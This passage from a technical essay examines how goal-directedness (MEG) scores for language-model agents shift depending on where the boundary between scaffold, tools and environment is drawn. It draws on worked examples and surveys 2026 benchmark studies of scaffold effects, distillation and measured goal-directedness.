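Developers sometimes move a decision like this from the model to a script. Rodionov did so with ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent had already been told when to reset a game. Rodionov told the model not to reset and had a scripted controller do it whenever a game was over. This small change closed roughly 34–60% of the gap between the general agent and one built for these games.

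The script improved performance in Rodionov's experiment, but in the patch example a similar move could lower the model's score without affecting performance. If the model decided when to submit, and never submitted a failed patch while it had tries left, it would score 0.627. If a script took over that decision, the system would still succeed 78.4% of the time, but the model's score would be 0.094.

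### Random guessing in the same scaffold

Suppose someone replaces the language model with a program that picks a patch at random. With three tested tries, it finds the correct patch 57.8% of the time. If the scaffold is in the environment, the guesser scores zero, because it is the uniform policy. If the scaffold is inside the system, the score is

0.578 × ln(0.578/0.25) + 0.422 × ln(0.422/0.75) = 0.485 − 0.243 = 0.242

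This is more than four times what the real model scores alone. The score is reasonable for the whole system, because a system that tests its guesses outputs correct patches far more often than one that doesn't. But it means a high score for a scaffolded system is not evidence of any skill in the model.

The problem grows with the number of tries.

| Tries | Real model succeeds | Guesser succeeds | Real model, scaffold outside | Real model, scaffold inside | Guesser, scaffold inside |
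|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 25.0% | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 2 | 64.0% | 43.8% | 0.083 | 0.337 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 57.8% | 0.094 | 0.627 | 0.242 |
| 4 | 87.0% | 68.4% | 0.095 | 0.858 | 0.415 |
| 5 | 92.2% | 76.3% | 0.088 | 1.028 | 0.578 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 0.038 | 1.343 | 1.108 |

When the scaffold counts as part of the agent and allows ten tries, the guesser scores more than 80% as high as the real model. If the scaffold is instead part of the environment, the real model's score peaks at four tries and then declines, because almost anything succeeds with enough tries.

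### Dividing the credit

The model's share of the 0.627 depends on whether the analyst adds the scaffold or the model first. Both orders start from a random guesser without a scaffold, which scores zero. Adding the scaffold first raises the score to 0.242, and replacing the guesser with the real model then adds 0.385, which is the model's share. If the analyst puts in the model first, its share is 0.054 and the scaffold gets the remaining 0.573.

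The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, averages each part's contribution over the possible orders of adding the parts. It gives the model (0.054 + 0.385)/2 = 0.220 and the scaffold (0.242 + 0.573)/2 = 0.408. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) uses the Shapley value to find out what reinforcement learning improves in agents that answer questions by searching. It divides the agent's work into reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing queries and giving the final answer. It then tests all 16 ways of assigning these jobs to the trained model or its untrained predecessor within the same run. Better queries accounted for at most 16% of the improvement in any agent.

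Chandradevan and colleagues also calculate interaction terms, which measure what components add only in combination. For the patch example, the interaction is 0.627 − 0.054 − 0.242 = 0.331, more than half the total. Most of it comes from the curve that converts success rates into nats, rather than from an unusually good match between the model and scaffold. Starting from a success rate of 25%, the model alone adds 15 percentage points and the scaffold alone adds 32.8. Together they add 53.4, only 5.6 more than the sum. If the gains had simply added up, to a success rate of 72.8%, the score would still have been 0.502 and the interaction 0.206.

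A simpler method is to remove one component at a time and record the loss. Here that assigns 0.385 to the model and 0.573 to the scaffold, which add up to 0.958, although the total to be divided is only 0.627. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) demonstrates this double counting with artificial components that work only as a pair. It also demonstrates the opposite error, in which two components do the same job, so removing either one causes no loss and neither gets any credit. Testing every combination avoids both errors and is feasible when there are few components. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five scaffold components.

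Even the Shapley value depends on what stands in for a missing component. Suppose the stand-in for the model is a program that always proposes the same patch, and each of the four patches is equally likely to be correct. Retrying doesn't help this program, so it succeeds 25% of the time with or without the scaffold and scores zero both ways. The Shapley values become 0.341 for the model and 0.287 for the scaffold. The model's share rises from 35% to 54%, although the model and scaffold are unchanged.

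So a claim about credit needs to include the comparison it's based on. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends stating what a component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. In the patch example, the scaffold uses an average of 1.96 model calls per bug and a perfect test that the model doesn't have when it works alone.

### Dividing by the ceiling

Another tempting correction is to divide each score by its ceiling, so that longer tasks don't get higher scores just for being longer. One proposal has a ceiling of ln 4 = 1.386, and three have a ceiling of 4.159. The results are

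0.054/1.386 = 0.039 and 0.094/4.159 = 0.023

Before the division, the model scored higher with the scaffold than without it. After the division, it scores lower with the scaffold, even though it succeeds nearly twice as often.

The ceiling for three proposals is misleading because no model can reach it by finding correct patches. Reaching it would require a single optimal policy, but many policies are optimal here because a model can fail twice and still succeed. A model that always picks the correct patch immediately scores only ln(64/37) = 0.548. Dividing by 0.548 instead of the ceiling of 4.159 gives 0.172 and restores the original order. A model that always picks a wrong patch scores higher, at ln(64/27) = 0.863, because failing three times in a row is less likely to happen by chance than succeeding at least once.

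### When retries don't help

All these numbers assume that the tries are independent. Suppose instead that the model always gives the same answer to a given bug, and that this answer is right for 40% of bugs. With one proposal it still scores 0.054. With the scaffold it still succeeds only 40% of the time, while a random guesser succeeds 57.8% of the time. If the three proposals are the decisions, the score is

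0.4 × ln(0.4/0.578) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.422) = −0.147 + 0.211 = 0.064

The score has gone up, but only because MEG ignores direction and the best-fitting model now avoids the correct patch.

The success rate on a single try therefore doesn't determine how much a scaffold can add. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a model plus a harness, and run it many times on each task. They distinguish "elicitation", which makes the agent succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes, from "expansion", which enables it to solve new tasks. On 100 tasks from LawBench, a legal benchmark, an optimised harness raised the single-attempt success rate by 25 percentage points. About 21 of those points came from tasks that the original agent had solved at least once in 64 attempts. The optimised agent solved seven tasks that the original never had, but failed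 to solve four that the original had.

### Training the scaffold into the model

Developers can also train a model to do in one call what used to take a scaffold, a process called distillation. Suppose a new model picks the correct patch with probability 0.784 in a single try, without tests. With c = 0.25, it scores 0.627 alone, the same as the old model and scaffold combined.

In October 2026, Gai, Block and Risteski tested whether a model of the same size can learn this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They used very small neural networks of about 680,000 parameters. The two tasks were writing strings of correctly nested brackets, known as Dyck languages, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box through a small maze to a target.

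They put a trained network into a scaffold that could undo its steps. After each step, a verifier estimated the chance of still reaching a valid solution, and the scaffold tended to retract steps that lowered it. For Sokoban they also tried A* search, which keeps a list of positions and explores the most promising one next. The network limited this search to the two moves to which it assigned the highest probability. They then trained student networks of the same size on written records of these searches and ran them without the scaffold.

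Students trained from scratch did worse than the original network. Students that started from the original network ended with accuracy close to its own and well below the scaffolded system's. Using 20,000 records instead of 1,000, training for longer, and changing the mix of puzzles each made little difference.

Gai and colleagues found three changes that narrowed the gap:

- **A larger student.** On Sokoban, the largest students overtook the backtracking scaffold. With A* search, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 but never closed.
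- **A simpler scaffold.** One version deleted the last four brackets whenever a checker reported a mistake. On familiar kinds of strings, the best student reached 97.0%, compared with 94.7% for the original network and 99.6% for the scaffold with a perfect checker. When the bracket types had unfamiliar frequencies, the best student reached only 68.0%, against 87.3% for the scaffold.
- **Longer reasoning.** On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a network trained to write out 19 or 20 of the steps matched a scaffold that checked each one.

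In the simpler scaffold, the student wrote a marker to backtrack, and something outside the network then deleted the brackets. An analyst would still have to decide whether that deletion belongs to the agent or the environment.

Gai and colleagues also prove that some students cannot reproduce what some scaffolds do. Their example is deciding whether a chain of arrows leads from one node of a graph to another. With the scaffold, the model only has to look up whether a particular arrow exists, while a student without the scaffold has to solve the whole problem. The scaffold keeps track of the nodes it has visited and finds the answer with at most N² lookups in a graph of N nodes.

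A network with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC⁰, the class of functions that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can compute. This holds even if the network writes out reasoning steps, as long as their number grows only logarithmically with the input's length. The graph problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, and most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no amount of training can make such a student solve every instance. The theorem is about graphs of unlimited size, so it doesn't prove that limited capacity held back the students on a 5 × 5 Sokoban grid. It also doesn't rule out distilling the patch example, which involves a single choice among four options.

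The gap also appeared with a real language model on competition mathematics. Gai and colleagues used a scaffold in which some calls to a 1.7-billion-parameter model proposed solutions independently and later calls combined them. The scaffold reached 43.6% with 85 calls, while a student of the same size levelled off at about 36%. A student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

Other researchers have had more success with a model of fixed size. In *Training with Harnesses*, Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to reproduce the behaviour it had shown inside a scaffold. The trained model solved 69.5% of mathematics problems within eight attempts alone and 69.1% with the scaffold. On a task classifying chemical reactions, the original model scored 30.1% alone and 79.0% with the scaffold, while the trained model scored 90.8% alone.

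This is weaker evidence of distillation than it looks, because the training also used correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the chemistry task reached 90.0% without a scaffold. The scaffolds were also simple, with one call to plan or draft and another to solve or verify, so the result fits the finding that simpler scaffolds are easier to absorb. Zhao and colleagues add that a model can absorb a way of reasoning but not live access to the outside world. In the patch example, a distilled model could learn to predict test results but couldn't run the tests.

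*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on spreadsheets, simulated apps and chemistry. The model averaged 23.3% with a minimal scaffold and 41.7% with specialised ones. After training, it averaged 44.3% with only the minimal scaffold, but a much stronger model had corrected its steps during the collection of the training data. When Ye and colleagues trained the model on records of its own work inside the specialised chemistry scaffold, it stayed at its starting score of 12%. Limited capacity may explain this, but Ye and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that the records relied on tools the model no longer had. Even with the corrections, it reached only 30% on chemistry, compared with 38% when it had the specialised scaffold and its program for checking molecules.

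### Whether to score the whole system

Distillation gives one reason to use the outer boundary, which encloses both model and scaffold. Someone who submits a bug gets a correct patch 78.4% of the time from either the old system or the distilled model, and at the outer boundary both score 0.627. At the inner boundary, which encloses only the model, the score rises from 0.094 to 0.627 because the developer has moved a procedure from code into the model's weights. If the score is meant to describe the behaviour users see, it shouldn't depend on where the developer stores the procedure. A developer could also easily lower the inner score on purpose by having a script take over decisions that the model was making well.

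Experiments by Gai and colleagues add some support. If a model often can't absorb its scaffold, some abilities belong only to the model and scaffold together, and scoring the model alone won't measure them.

A score measured at the outer boundary doesn't show which parts of the system produce the behavior. The old system and the distilled model have the same score, but they respond differently when someone changes their parts.

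| Change | Old model and scaffold | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Only one try, without a test | 40.0% | 78.4% |
| Random guesser replaces the model | 57.8% | 25.0% |
| Three tested tries | 78.4% | 99.0% if tries are independent |

These differences matter for predicting what a model will do in another setting. The distilled model keeps its skill in a different scaffold, whereas the old model loses most of its success, which depended on the original scaffold's code. Retries could also raise the distilled model's success rate to 99.0%, but they would add nothing if it always made the same mistakes on the same bugs.

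A model that is no longer present may have designed the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, which then perform better without any training. An outer score for such a system combines the weaker model's choices with the stronger model's design. An inner score excludes the design but still depends on it, because the design determines how well random guessing would do.

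## Tools, tokens and measured scaffold effects in language-model agents

A scaffold also gives a language model its tools and determines what counts as one action. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists an "action interface" among the six components of a harness, its term for the scaffold. That interface may accept a choice among four tools, a shell command or any text. The same model can get very different MEG scores depending on which of these the analyst treats as its decision.

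### A calculator inside or outside the agent

Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that each have ten possible answers, and it can call one of four tools. It picks the calculator 90% of the time, and the calculator is right 95% of the time. The other three tools don't help, so after calling one of them the model guesses and is right one time in ten. Overall, it answers correctly in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 86.5% of runs.

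If the tools belong to the environment, the decision is which tool to call. The calculator is the best of four options, so s = 0.9, c = 0.25 and the score is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.75) = 1.153 − 0.201 = 0.951

If the analyst absorbs the tools, the output is one of ten answers. Now s = 0.865, c = 0.1 and the score is

0.865 × ln(0.865/0.1) + 0.135 × ln(0.135/0.9) = 1.866 − 0.256 = 1.610

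An inaccurate calculator affects the two scores very differently. In the table, the model picks the calculator 90% of the time, no matter how often the calculator is right.

| Calculator is right | Correct answers | Tools outside | Tools inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86.5% | 0.951 | 1.610 |
| 30% | 28% | 0.951 | 0.128 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.951 | 0.013 |

A calculator that is right 30% of the time is still the best tool available, so the score with the tools outside the agent, which measures the choice of tool, stays at 0.951. The score with the tools inside the agent falls by more than nine tenths, because it measures the whole system's answers. At 10% accuracy, the choice of tool makes no difference and both scores are zero. At 5%, the calculator is the worst tool, and the score with the tools outside returns to 0.951 because MEG is the same for minimizing a utility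 as for maximizing it.

Someone who knows only how often the agent answers correctly could easily get the outside score wrong. As with the mouse on the icy floor, the formula needs the rates of choosing the best option, which a benchmark that reports only success doesn't provide. Picking a tool at random leads to a correct answer 31.25% of the time, so using success rates would mean putting s = 0.865 and c = 0.3125 into the formula, which gives an incorrect score of 0.66.

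The analyst can also leave the tools outside the agent and label both the tool call and the final answer as decisions. The ceiling is then ln 4 + ln 10 = 3.689, but the score is still 1.610. An arithmetic question determines its own answer, so a goal-pursuing model that sees the question needs no calculator, and the choice of tool adds nothing to the score.

Suppose instead that the answer is a number in a database that only one of the four tools can read. That tool returns the right number 95% of the time, its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong numbers, and the language model always repeats what it returns. The language model still succeeds in 86.5% of runs, but its score is now 3.009. No policy can do well without the right tool, so MEG's best-fitting model calls it 91% of the time and repeats its answer 99% of the time. MEG's hypothetical agents can use anything their inputs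 determine, however hard it is to compute, so they never need a calculator, but they do need a database for information their inputs don't determine.

### Tokens or complete calls

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. An analyst could therefore treat every token as a decision. Take the model that picks the correct one of four patches 40% of the time, which scores 0.054 when the decision is the choice of patch. Suppose that random text produces the correct patch once in 10¹² attempts. The score on raw tokens is

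0.4 × ln(0.4/10⁻¹²) + 0.6 × ln 0.6 = 10.69 − 0.31 = 10.38

The model succeeds exactly as often as before. Most of the difference is credit for grammar and format, and a second model helps to show how much. It always writes one of the four patches correctly but picks among them at random. It scores zero on the choice of patch, and on raw tokens it scores

0.25 × ln(0.25/10⁻¹²) + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = 6.56 − 0.22 = 6.35

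A model that can write patches but cannot tell which one is right scores 61% of the 10.38 nats. The other 4.03 nats come from raising the success rate from 25% to 40%. The same improvement adds only 0.054 nats when the alternatives are other patches, whereas on raw tokens each additional success counts as an improvement over gibberish.

The credit also depends on success. A model that always writes a well-formed but wrong patch scores practically zero on raw tokens, because a wrong patch serves the goal of fixing the bug no better than gibberish. It would score about 26 nats if the target were whether the text is a well-formed patch, assuming random text produces each of the four patches equally often.

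When the chance rate c is tiny, the score is approximately

s × ln(1/c) − H(s)

where H(s) is the entropy of an event with probability s and is never more than 0.693. The score then depends mostly on how much exact text a success requires. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and only one string of text works, each required token adds 0.4 × ln(100,000) = 4.6 nats. Renaming a variable so that the patch is two tokens longer would add 9.2 nats.

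Some scaffolds filter out any token that could not be part of a valid call. If the filter is in the environment and leaves the model only the four patches to choose from, c is 0.25 and the score is again 0.054. If the analyst counts the filter as part of the agent but still compares the output with random text, the score stays at 10.38. A random guesser behind the same filter would then score 6.35, even though the filter alone makes its calls valid.

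For a model that never makes a format error, adding such a filter changes only the description, but real agents do make these errors. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agents on two scientific benchmarks almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they succeeded. In *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a scaffold called OpenHands stopped 55 runs because the model kept repeating the same failing action, and only one of those runs scored above zero. In 48 of them, the model Kimi K3 was sending an edit command without the text to insert. For such a model, a filter that forces complete commands is a physical change that could raise the success rate.

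### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

Several groups have run the same model in different scaffolds. None calculated MEG scores, but their success rates show how much a physical change of scaffold can matter.

The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues built to compare agents on nine benchmarks. One of these, SWE-bench Verified Mini, has 50 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. HAL includes runs in SWE-Agent, a scaffold with its own interface for editing code, and in HAL Generalist, which uses the same general-purpose tools for every benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites HAL results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL Generalist, while GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort solved 46% and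 12%.

HAL's leaderboard page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists one run of 50 tasks for each of these results, so each percentage point is half a task. Still, each model solved 17 fewer tasks with one scaffold than with the other, which is hard to attribute to chance, and Kapoor and colleagues found that SWE-Agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on this benchmark. Claude led GPT-5 by 22 points in both scaffolds, so the effects of model and scaffold are additive for these two models.

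Zhang and colleagues also claim that such gaps are much larger than the spread between models within either scaffold, but the leaderboard doesn't support this. In SWE-Agent alone, the models range from 6% or less for DeepSeek R1 to 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high reasoning effort. The claim is more plausible for models of similar strength, which are the paper's main concern.

These results also date from 2025. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of the full benchmark in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line.

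A newer comparison found that the scaffold had almost no effect. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026), Dan, Da and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 programming tasks in an earlier benchmark. They then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642 tasks, with one counted attempt per combination. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Nearly all the remaining variance was unexplained.

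*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four scaffolds on 67 office tasks that mix languages, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code, the scaffold made by its developer, and 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four. Each score is the average grade, with partial credit, from the best of three runs, so it cannot be used as a success rate in the MEG formula. When Li, Liu and colleagues instead took the best of three attempts at each task separately, Claude's gap between the two scaffolds shrank from 0.225 to 0.141. Some of the deficit in Codex therefore comes from tasks that Claude can do there but doesn't do every time.

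In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The benchmarks included 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Moving Claude Opus 5 from OpenHands to a leaner scaffold called Pi lowered its success rate from 57% to 30%, but the same move raised GPT-6 Astra's from 49% to 60%.

The table gives the best and worst scaffold for each model in these comparisons.

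| Model | Benchmark | Best scaffold | Worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | SWE-Agent, 68% | HAL Generalist, 34% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | SWE-bench Verified Mini | SWE-Agent, 46% | HAL Generalist, 12% |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Pi, 96.6% | mini-swe-agent, 95.6% |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | OpenCode, 97.7% | Pi, 96.0% |
| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | OpenCode, 91.6% | Pi, 84.1% |
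| Claude Opus 4.8 | PolyWorkBench | Claude Code, 0.923 | Codex, 0.698 |
| GLM-5.1 | PolyWorkBench | Hermes, 0.790 | Codex, 0.781 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 4 | OpenHands, 57% | Pi, 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4 | Pi, 60% | OpenHands, 49% |

### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each percentage is a share of. The 0.3% from Dan and colleagues is a share of the variance in whether a single attempt succeeds. Most of that variance comes from luck and differences in task difficulty, so even a large scaffold effect would look small. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HAL, the average success rate over the two scaffolds is 51%, so the variance of a single attempt is 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.250. Each scaffold is 17 points from the average, so the choice of scaffold contributes 0.17² = 0.029. A scaffold that doubles the success rate therefore explains only 12% of the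 variance.

Zhang and colleagues use a different statistic, the ratio of the variance between scaffolds to the variance between models. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks, twice each, and the ratio for the nine average success rates was 7.8. The same calculation on Dan and colleagues' nine success rates yields 0.22, so the two experiments give conflicting results even with the same statistic.

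The choice of models and scaffolds explains much of that. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked three models that were close together on a public leaderboard. Their scaffolds ranged from a minimal one, without retries or checks, to one that checks its own work, detects errors and can return to an earlier state. Comparing similar models and different scaffolds will produce a high ratio. Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds that programmers use, and one of their models, Inkling, was clearly weaker than the other two. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their ratio is universal. They also report that model rankings reversed in six of nine comparisons, but some of these reversals are very weak evidence. With the minimal scaffold, for example, GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 by half a percentage point, which is one run in 200.

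Differences between scaffolds are also harder to see when scores are near the maximum. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve at least 95% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold can raise their scores only slightly. The score of Inkling, a weaker model, varies by 7.5 points across scaffolds.

An average over models can hide large effects in opposite directions. Moving from OpenHands to Pi lowered Claude Opus 5's score by 27 points and raised GPT-6 Astra's by 11, so the average over the two fell by only 8. Li, Zhou and colleagues read the runs to find out why such differences arise. Pi has no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands, which probably helps it in Pi. Models usually fixed their mistakes without being prompted if the scaffold reported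 the failure in a form they could use.

The effect of a scaffold therefore depends on the model, the tasks and the scaffold it is compared with. Neither HAL's 34 points nor SWE-Bench Pro V2's 0.3% is a general estimate of how much scaffolds matter.

### Turning success rates into scores

Converting these results into MEG scores requires a chance rate, which is how often random actions would fix a real bug. Nobody has measured this rate, so the table gives the MEG scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5's two success rates on HAL at two assumed chance rates.

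| Success rate | Chance rate 10⁻⁶ | Chance rate 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 8.77 | 18.16 |
| 34% | 4.06 | 8.75 |

At a fixed chance rate, halving the success rate roughly halves the score. But the score can barely change if the second scaffold also requires more actions. For example, if a fix takes twice as many exact actions in the second scaffold as in the first, so that the chance rate falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the model scores 8.77 in the first and 8.75 in the second, although it solves half as many tasks in the second.

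This is an idealisation, because real tasks differ in their chance rates, many different patches can fix the same bug, and commands can fail at random. A longer run lowers the chance rate only if success requires the extra actions. Optional retries raise it, as they did for the random guesser in the patch example.

However, the number of actions varies a lot between scaffolds. On the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, Li, Zhou and colleagues recorded 2,560 calls to GPT-6 Astra in Pi (about 41 per task) and 11,879 in a scaffold called DeepSeek Harness (about 189 per task). The success rates were 60% and 52%, respectively. If each call counts as one decision with the same number of options, the less successful combination has a ceiling more than four times as high.

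### Do models use the capabilities they have?

Two studies have measured goal-directedness in language models directly. Neither reports MEG scores, and each holds something fixed that MEG does not.

Everitt and colleagues hold the model's capabilities fixed. They object that measures such as MEG mix up trying with ability, since a system can fail at a goal because it lacks the skill. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

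(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

A value of 1 means the model does as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

To estimate a model's capabilities, Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and tested those separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block. They took the errors from that test, added them to the true heights in the tower task and simulated a model that picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The simulation gives the height the model should reach if it measures as carefully as it can.

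The second task was to plan two towers of nearly equal height from blocks of known height. In the third, the model also had to build the towers. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each step had a 20% chance of being followed by a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined all of this with noisy measurement. The experiments tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, using three, four and five blocks, with 30 runs per setting.

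Most models did not make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall short only on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and carried on without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

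The ranking of the models was similar across the four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable trait. The measure depends on the assumption that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. If a model is careless in both, the measure underestimates its capability and so overestimates its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues tested the models without scaffolds, so their results cannot show whether a scaffold changes how fully a model uses its abilities.

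The calculator example shows how this measure differs from MEG. Suppose that the model always picks the calculator when choosing a tool is its only task, so with full use of its capabilities it would be right 95% of the time. With the tools outside, its goal-directedness is

(0.865 − 0.3125) / (0.95 − 0.3125) = 0.867

With the calculator that is right 30% of the time, the ratio is (0.28 − 0.15) / (0.30 − 0.15), which is also 0.867. If the analyst counts the tools as part of the agent and compares the system with random answers, both ratios become 0.90. Moving the boundary still changes the result slightly, but a bad calculator no longer lowers it, because the best achievable performance falls too. With the tools inside the agent, MEG fell from 1.610 to 0.128 when the calculator got worse.

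### What the model seems to know

Arghal and colleagues kept the model, the instructions and the basic task fixed and varied the difficulty. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in a maze drawn as text. The model saw the entire maze before each step, so it didn't need memory or exploration. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten mazes for each combination and ten runs per maze.

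The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) and 78.7% on the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training that keys matter in games.

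They also trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity just before the model began to reason. The probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls.

They could then judge the moves against the maze as the model seemed to represent it. In a causal influence diagram, this changes the input to the decision from the real maze to the reconstructed one. Similarly, if a thermostat's sensor is treated as part of the environment, its misreadings no longer count as the controller's errors. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

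That conclusion is plausible but far from certain. In an open maze, two of the four moves are often optimal, so some wrong moves would be optimal in a slightly different maze by chance. Across all moves, the real maze explained the model's behaviour better than the reconstruction did: about 87% of moves were optimal in the real maze and 82.5% in the reconstruction. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal made the reconstruction fit better than the real maze, but it also made it easier for a move to count as optimal.

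The activity that the probe reads may not drive the model's moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered that activity in a single layer, at the positions where they had trained the probe, the model's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when they altered all layers at once, either at the maze text or just before the answer.

The reconstruction also depended on timing. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while a second probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. An analyst who uses the model's own picture of the maze as the input to its decision therefore also has to choose when to read it.

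## Which shifts are artifacts and which are real

The same thermostat in the same heated room scores 0.693, 0.368 or 0.120 depending on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, and a finer temperature scale raises the 0.120 score to 1.158. Each of these differences should be classified in one of three ways.

A shift in the score is an artifact if the old and new descriptions make the same predictions about the goal. Both must imply the same success rate and agree on what would happen to that rate if someone replaced or rewired the part the analyst is studying.

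A shift reflects a change in what is being measured if the system is the same but the score now concerns different choices, information, goals or standards of comparison. Some physical change would then change one score but not the other. For example, a better sensor raises the score of the sensor and controller together, but not the controller's own score, which is already at its maximum.

A shift reflects a change in the system if the actual probabilities differ, so that old recordings no longer describe it.

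### Five tests

The quickest test is to divide each score by its ceiling. This removes differences that come only from the length of the record. The thermostat and sensor score 0.368 for one hour and 8.83 over 24 independent hours, and both scores are 53% of their ceilings. Division does not remove the effect of a finer scale. The heated room rises from 17% of its ceiling with two temperature levels to 50% with ten. Division also fails to reveal a problem with the cellar, which scores 100% of its ceiling on both scales. It can even reverse a ranking when the ceiling is out of reach at any level of skill, as it did for the language model with three tries at a patch.

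An analyst can also recode a variable more finely or more coarsely while keeping the goal the same. If the score changes, part of it came from the coding. Suppose the analyst lists nine ways for the 80% mouse to walk away from the cheese instead of one. The chance rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the score rises from 0.19 to 1.36. If the analyst instead splits each direction into five variants, the chance rate stays at 0.5 and the score stays at 0.19. This holds even if the mouse always uses the same variant, because wanting cheese gives it no reason to prefer one. Where the shortcut formula applies, the number of options affects the score only by changing the share of them that reach the goal.

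A score can persist after recoding and still mislead, as the cellar's does when five of the ten temperature levels count as comfortable. Coarsening can also discard a real distinction. When the heater moves a room between 19 and 21 degrees, its controller can score 0.693 for the exact temperature but zero for a comfort band that includes both. The drop is not an artifact, because the recoding has changed the goal.

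Replacing a component with a random or inert one shows how much of the score depends on it, but the result varies with the replacement. With the three-try scaffold inside the boundary, the language model and scaffold together score 0.627. Replacing the model with a random guesser lowers the score by 0.385, to 0.242. Replacing it with a program that always proposes the same patch lowers the score to zero, so by that comparison the whole 0.627 depends on the model. Replacement also misses the contribution of a component that has a backup, because the backup takes over.

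If the analyst only wants to compare two systems, a shift in scores matters mainly when it reverses their ranking, so an inflated scale that keeps the order does little harm. The language model outscores the random guesser whether the scaffold is inside or outside the boundary, but the heated room beats the cellar at both inner boundaries and loses to it at the outer one. Mixing scales can hide this reversal, because the heated room's 1.158 on ten levels looks better than the cellar's 0.693 on two. A reversal alone doesn't show that either score is an artifact. The broken thermostat and the working one swap places when the target changes from the room's temperature to whether it matches the request, and each ranking is correct for its target.

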